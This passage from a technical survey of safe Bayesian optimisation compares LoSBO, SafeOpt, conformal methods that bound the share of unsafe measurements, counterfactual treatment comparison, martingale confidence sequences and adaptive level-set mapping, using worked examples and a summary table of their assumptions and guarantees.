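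SafeOpt got past this point by measuring again, since a second reading narrowed its interval. LoSBO does not average readings, but it can certify a neighbour from any single one, so only the highest reading at an input matters. The true value at x = 1.5 is 0.67, and LoSBO needs a reading of at least 0.75 there to certify x = 2. If the errors are uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, each further measurement has a 30% chance of being high enough.

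If L is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. With L = 0.5, LoSBO certifies x = 2.5, the same unsafe input that SafeOpt certified. The true value there is −0.34, and a reading of that value would differ from the first reading by 1.84. With L = 0.5 and an error of up to 0.2 in each reading, the difference between the two inputs could be at most 1.65. The reading would therefore prove that L is too small, but only after the unsafe measurement.

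A smaller underestimate of L can be harmless. The steepest slope of f is 1.04, but on this grid any L of 0.75 or more keeps every measurement safe, because safety depends on the average slope between a measured input and an unsafe one.

The noise bound E also needs care, because normally distributed noise can exceed any bound. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.2, 2.3% of readings are too high by more than E, and the probability of at least one such reading in 20 is 37%. Raising E to 0.33 lowers that probability to 1%, so the guarantee holds with 99% probability instead of always. Fiedler and colleagues also allow the noise bound to vary with the input and over time, and other increasing functions of distance to replace L·d(x, x′).

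### How LoSBO compares with SafeOpt

In the simulations with functions of norm 10, LoSBO with β = 2 made no unsafe measurements. It failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30% for SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. Its final answer was 91% of the way from the threshold to the maximum, compared with 82% for SafeOpt.

The size of the safety margin explains most of this difference. The noise in these simulations never exceeded 0.01, and LoSBO subtracted twice that amount from each reading. If the kernel has signal variance 1 and the model's noise variance is 0.01, as in the simulations, the valid band for B = 10 extends about 1.0 below the estimate after one reading at the seed, which is fifty times LoSBO's margin.

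The absence of safety violations adds little evidence, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and generated noise within the bound, so the theorem applied to every run. The performance figures are more informative, although they come from functions of a single input. The experiment also placed each seed where f was at least E above the threshold, which makes it easier for LoSBO to start.

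The wrong length scale that made SafeOpt unsafe could not affect LoSBO's safety. Both algorithms performed worse with a length scale five times too short than with one four times too long.

LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore the whole reachable set. SafeOpt's proof relies on repeated measurements narrowing the same intervals that certify new inputs. LoSBO can stop measuring at an input because the Gaussian process has little uncertainty left about f there, even if no reading has yet been high enough to certify a neighbour. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such failures exist but saw none in their experiments. If a search stalls, the user can raise β without risking safety.

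The LoSBO paper recommends setting E to twice the noise bound if false alarms near the threshold are costly. This caution can permanently stop the search. With E = 0.4 in the cosine example, the highest possible reading at x = 1.5 is 0.87, and 0.87 − 0.4 − 0.55 is negative, so LoSBO can never certify x = 2.

SafeOpt and LoSBO both need a finite grid of inputs, which becomes impractical in more than about three dimensions. Each reading certifies a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around its input as safe, and a variant called LoS-GP-UCB instead searches each ball separately for the point with the highest upper edge μ(x) + βσ(x). It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

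One objection is that nobody knows L either. The original SafeOpt also needs L, so LoSBO removes the norm bound and adds only a bound on the noise. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can interpret L as the largest effect of a small change in a setting, and the noise bound as the largest measurement error. In their 2025 paper on control, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave practitioners to judge each case. This answer is good for a machine with well-understood physics but less convincing for nerve stimulation, where a small increase in current might turn a tolerable response into a seizure.

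### Limiting the share of unsafe measurements

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes nothing about the shape of f, but the user must accept that up to a share α of the measurements will be unsafe. Conformal prediction methods set the width of prediction intervals from past errors instead of relying on the model's uncertainty estimates. Here the errors are unsafe measurements, which the algorithm uses to adjust β.

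The algorithm certifies inputs by the lower edge of the band alone, like the practical version of SafeOpt-MC, and keeps a running score e. After each round it updates the score by

e ← e + η(v − a),

where v is 1 if the measurement was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is an internal target slightly below α. The next multiplier is

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2),

with e first limited to the range from 0 to 1. A score of zero or less gives β = 0. A score of 1 or more makes β infinite, and the algorithm then measures only at seeds.

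For noise-free measurements the proof is a matter of counting. Over T rounds, e changes by η times the difference between the number of violations and aT. No violation can happen while e is 1 or more, so e always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). If e starts at e₁, the number of violations is therefore less than

aT + (1 − a) + (1 − e₁)/η.

The algorithm sets a = (αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η)/(T − 1), which makes this expression equal to αT.

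Suppose that T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, so that a is 0.276. The first multiplier β is 0, so the algorithm relies on the posterior mean alone. If the first measurement is unsafe, e rises to 1.45 and the second measurement must be at a seed. If that one is safe, e falls to 0.90 and β becomes 1.6. Two more safe measurements lower β to 0.45 and then to 0, and the algorithm again relies on the posterior mean alone.

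Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above zero, but the proof needs a to be at least zero. With η = 2 and e₁ = 0, this requires αT ≥ 1.5, so the proof covers a violation rate of 1% only in runs of at least 150 rounds. With 30 rounds and α = 5%, a is exactly zero, and a single violation confines the algorithm to the seeds for the rest of the run.

The guarantee does not protect the first patients, because β responds only to violations that have already happened. Starting with e₁ = 0.99 makes the first multiplier more cautious, at 2.6, but does not limit the probability that the first measurement is unsafe. A rule that tried αT settings at random and then used only the seeds would have the same guarantee. Violations are also counted without regard to severity, so a brief twinge and a seizure each count as one.

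Noisy measurements do not always show whether a violation has occurred. Zhang and colleagues count a measurement as unsafe unless it exceeds the threshold by a margin. They choose the margin so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the T measurements is too high by more than the margin. For 25 rounds, δ = 0.1 and normal noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

This requires a known limit on how often large errors occur. The user can estimate that limit from recorded errors, but needs at least 130,000 of them to have 99% confidence in the estimate for the same 25 rounds.

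In a simulation with one input and noise-free measurements, Zhang and colleagues gave SafeOpt and the conformal algorithm a length scale of 2.7 instead of the correct 0.9. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the early search, while the conformal algorithm's rate stayed below its 30% target throughout. The conformal algorithm also found better values, reaching 97.5% of the optimum by round 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by round 25.

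When the kernel and norm bound were correct, tolerating violations improved the result very little. After 20 rounds, the conformal algorithm with α = 10% had reached 84.5% of the optimum, while SafeOpt had reached 83% without a violation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested film recommendations for ten users, counting any film rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SafeOpt with a guessed norm bound of 3 recommended some unsafe films, while the conformal algorithm kept the share of unsafe films within each chosen limit. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, the conformal algorithm met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met the same target only when the noise was large, because more noise widens its band. A limit on the average violation rate suits film recommendations because a bad recommendation wastes an evening at most.

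### Comparing a new treatment with the usual one

A new treatment is often acceptable if it is not much worse than the usual one. But when a patient receives the new treatment, we cannot observe what the usual treatment would have done for them. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates this missing outcome from the records of earlier patients who had the usual treatment.

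The method trains a predictor on one part of the records and uses the other part to measure how far actual outcomes exceed the predictions. Adding a high quantile of these differences to a new patient's prediction gives an upper limit U on the outcome under the usual treatment. This limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε. The new treatment counts as safe if its outcome is at least U minus a user-chosen tolerance.

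The algorithm then adjusts β as Zhang and colleagues do, but with the stricter target (α − ε)/(1 − ε) to allow for cases where U is too low. With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. If the safety rule contains four such estimates, the target falls to about 1%, and reaching it takes nearly 150 rounds with the settings above.

This method requires the earlier and new patients to be comparable. If a second hospital treats older patients, for example, the user must know how to reweight the records to match. Avery and colleagues state their guarantee as a probability in each round, but the online part of the proof limits only the share of violations over all rounds, so the first treatment could still be almost certain to be unsafe.

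Avery and colleagues tested the method on the reactor simulator and film ratings, not on patients. Violations stayed below the chosen rate, and most of the measurements the algorithm flagged as unsafe were safe. If the predictions are poor, U is so high that the algorithm keeps returning to the usual treatment. They stress that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most medical uses.

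### Conformal intervals for an optimiser

Conformal prediction can also correct the intervals an optimiser uses. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, construct the interval at x by trying many possible values for the next reading. They keep a value unless it is much less plausible under the Gaussian process than the existing readings.

If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the conformal prediction set contains the next reading with at least the stated probability. This holds even if the Gaussian process is wrong, though a poor model usually makes the sets wider. The optimiser then favours regions close enough to existing data for the conformal predictions to be reliable.

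An optimiser chooses each input in response to earlier readings, so its data are not exchangeable. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee then does not apply, although in many of their tests their method improved coverage considerably without slowing the search. Even with exchangeable data, the guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs, so it could be 95% overall but much lower near the safety boundary.

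### Intervals that stay valid under a wrong prior

Another approach keeps confidence intervals but drops the assumption about the prior. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2021) treats f as a fixed function and uses the Gaussian process only as a working model, though it still requires the noise model to be correct.

Let P be the density that the Gaussian process, including noise, gives to all the readings so far. Let Q(f) be their density if f is the true function and only the noise is random. For the true f, the ratio P/Q(f) starts at 1, and its expected value after the next reading always equals its current value, because any density that the Gaussian process assigns to that reading integrates to 1.

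A quantity with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

The set of all functions with P/Q(f) < 1/δ therefore contains the true one at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a sequence of sets is called a confidence sequence. The algorithm may choose inputs adaptively, and the argument never uses the prior being correct. For normal noise with variance λ, the condition becomes

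Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/λ < 2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + K/λ) + yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The same determinant appears in the frequentist multiplier. The last term is large when the Gaussian process fits the readings badly, so a wrong prior makes the set wider but not invalid.

The earlier worked example had a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The table compares the ordinary 95% posterior interval at x = 0 with the 95% confidence sequence, including for a surprising reading of 20.

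| Readings at x = 0 | Posterior interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of 2 | 0.72 to 2.48 | 0.36 to 3.64 |
| 100 readings, average 2 | 1.90 to 2.09 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| One reading of 20 | 15.1 to 16.9 | 11 to 29 |
| 100 readings, average 20 | 19.85 to 20.05 | 19.0 to 21.0 |

When the readings are consistent with the prior, the confidence sequence is about twice as wide as the posterior interval, partly because it is valid at all times and the posterior interval is not. After a single reading of 20, the posterior interval doesn't contain the reading, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The confidence sequence is centred on the reading and is more than five times as wide as it was for a reading of 2. After 100 readings averaging 20, it is still ten times as wide as the posterior interval.

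The condition involves f only at the measured inputs, so without a further assumption f could take any value elsewhere, and no new input can be certified. Given a Lipschitz constant L for f, one could subtract L·d(x, x′) from the lower end of the interval at x to get a lower bound at a neighbour x′. This would certify neighbours much as LoSBO does, but with averaged readings and no limit on the largest error. The result would hold with high probability instead of always, and it would still depend on L.

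### Mapping a level set without a Gaussian process

Someone who only needs a map of the level set can do without a Gaussian process. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, divide the domain into cells and fit a simple function in each. They assume that f has a finite Lipschitz constant, and that the volume of the region where f is within r of the threshold is at most proportional to r. The second condition excludes functions that are nearly flat at the threshold.

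The algorithm splits a cell only if the fitted function comes close to h, relative to the error expected for a cell of that size. Each value of f is typically an average over random simulations. If the fitting error falls with the square of the cell width, halving the width requires the error in each average to be four times smaller, which takes sixteen times as many simulations at each point. Refining only near the boundary avoids most of this extra computation. With errors measured as a root mean square, each tenfold improvement in accuracy increases the reduction in computation relative to a uniform grid by a factor of about 5.6.

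Croci and colleagues prove bounds on how the work grows with the required accuracy, but the bounds contain constants that the user does not know, so they don't provide a 95% guarantee for a particular map. The method is also unsuitable for safe exploration because it begins by measuring throughout the domain.

### The methods side by side

The table includes three approaches from earlier sections for comparison. "Always" means in every run in which the assumption holds.

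| Method | Main assumptions | Type of guarantee | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid band | Norm of f at most B, correct L, limited noise | All measurements safe, with high probability | Measurements can be unsafe from the start |
| Bayesian band | f is a draw from the prior | Band contains f with high probability, averaged over functions | The band can miss f almost every time for some functions |
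| Norm estimated from random functions | Norm of f follows the same distribution as the random norms | All measurements safe with high probability, partly averaged over functions; the proof for all rounds is doubtful | B can be too low, with the same risk as SafeOpt |
| LoSBO | Correct L and noise bound E | All measurements safe, always | A single reading can certify an unsafe input |
| Conformal control of β, noise-free | Safe seeds, enough rounds | At most a share α of measurements unsafe, always | The violation rate can exceed α |
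| Conformal control of β, noisy | Safe seeds, enough rounds, known limit on large errors | At most a share α unsafe, with high probability | The algorithm can overlook violations |
| Counterfactual version | Safe fallback, enough rounds, comparable or correctly reweighted patients | Limited violation rate, on average over time | The new treatment can be worse than the usual one more often than α allows |
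| Conformal sets in optimisation | Exchangeable readings | Next reading inside the set, on average over inputs | No coverage guarantee, as in any adaptive search |
| Martingale confidence sequence | Correct noise model | Valid at all measured inputs and times, with high probability | The intervals can be too narrow |
| Adaptive grid | Finite L, f not too flat at the threshold, known error rates | Average error shrinks at a known rate; no safety guarantee | The map can be wrong or cost more than predicted |
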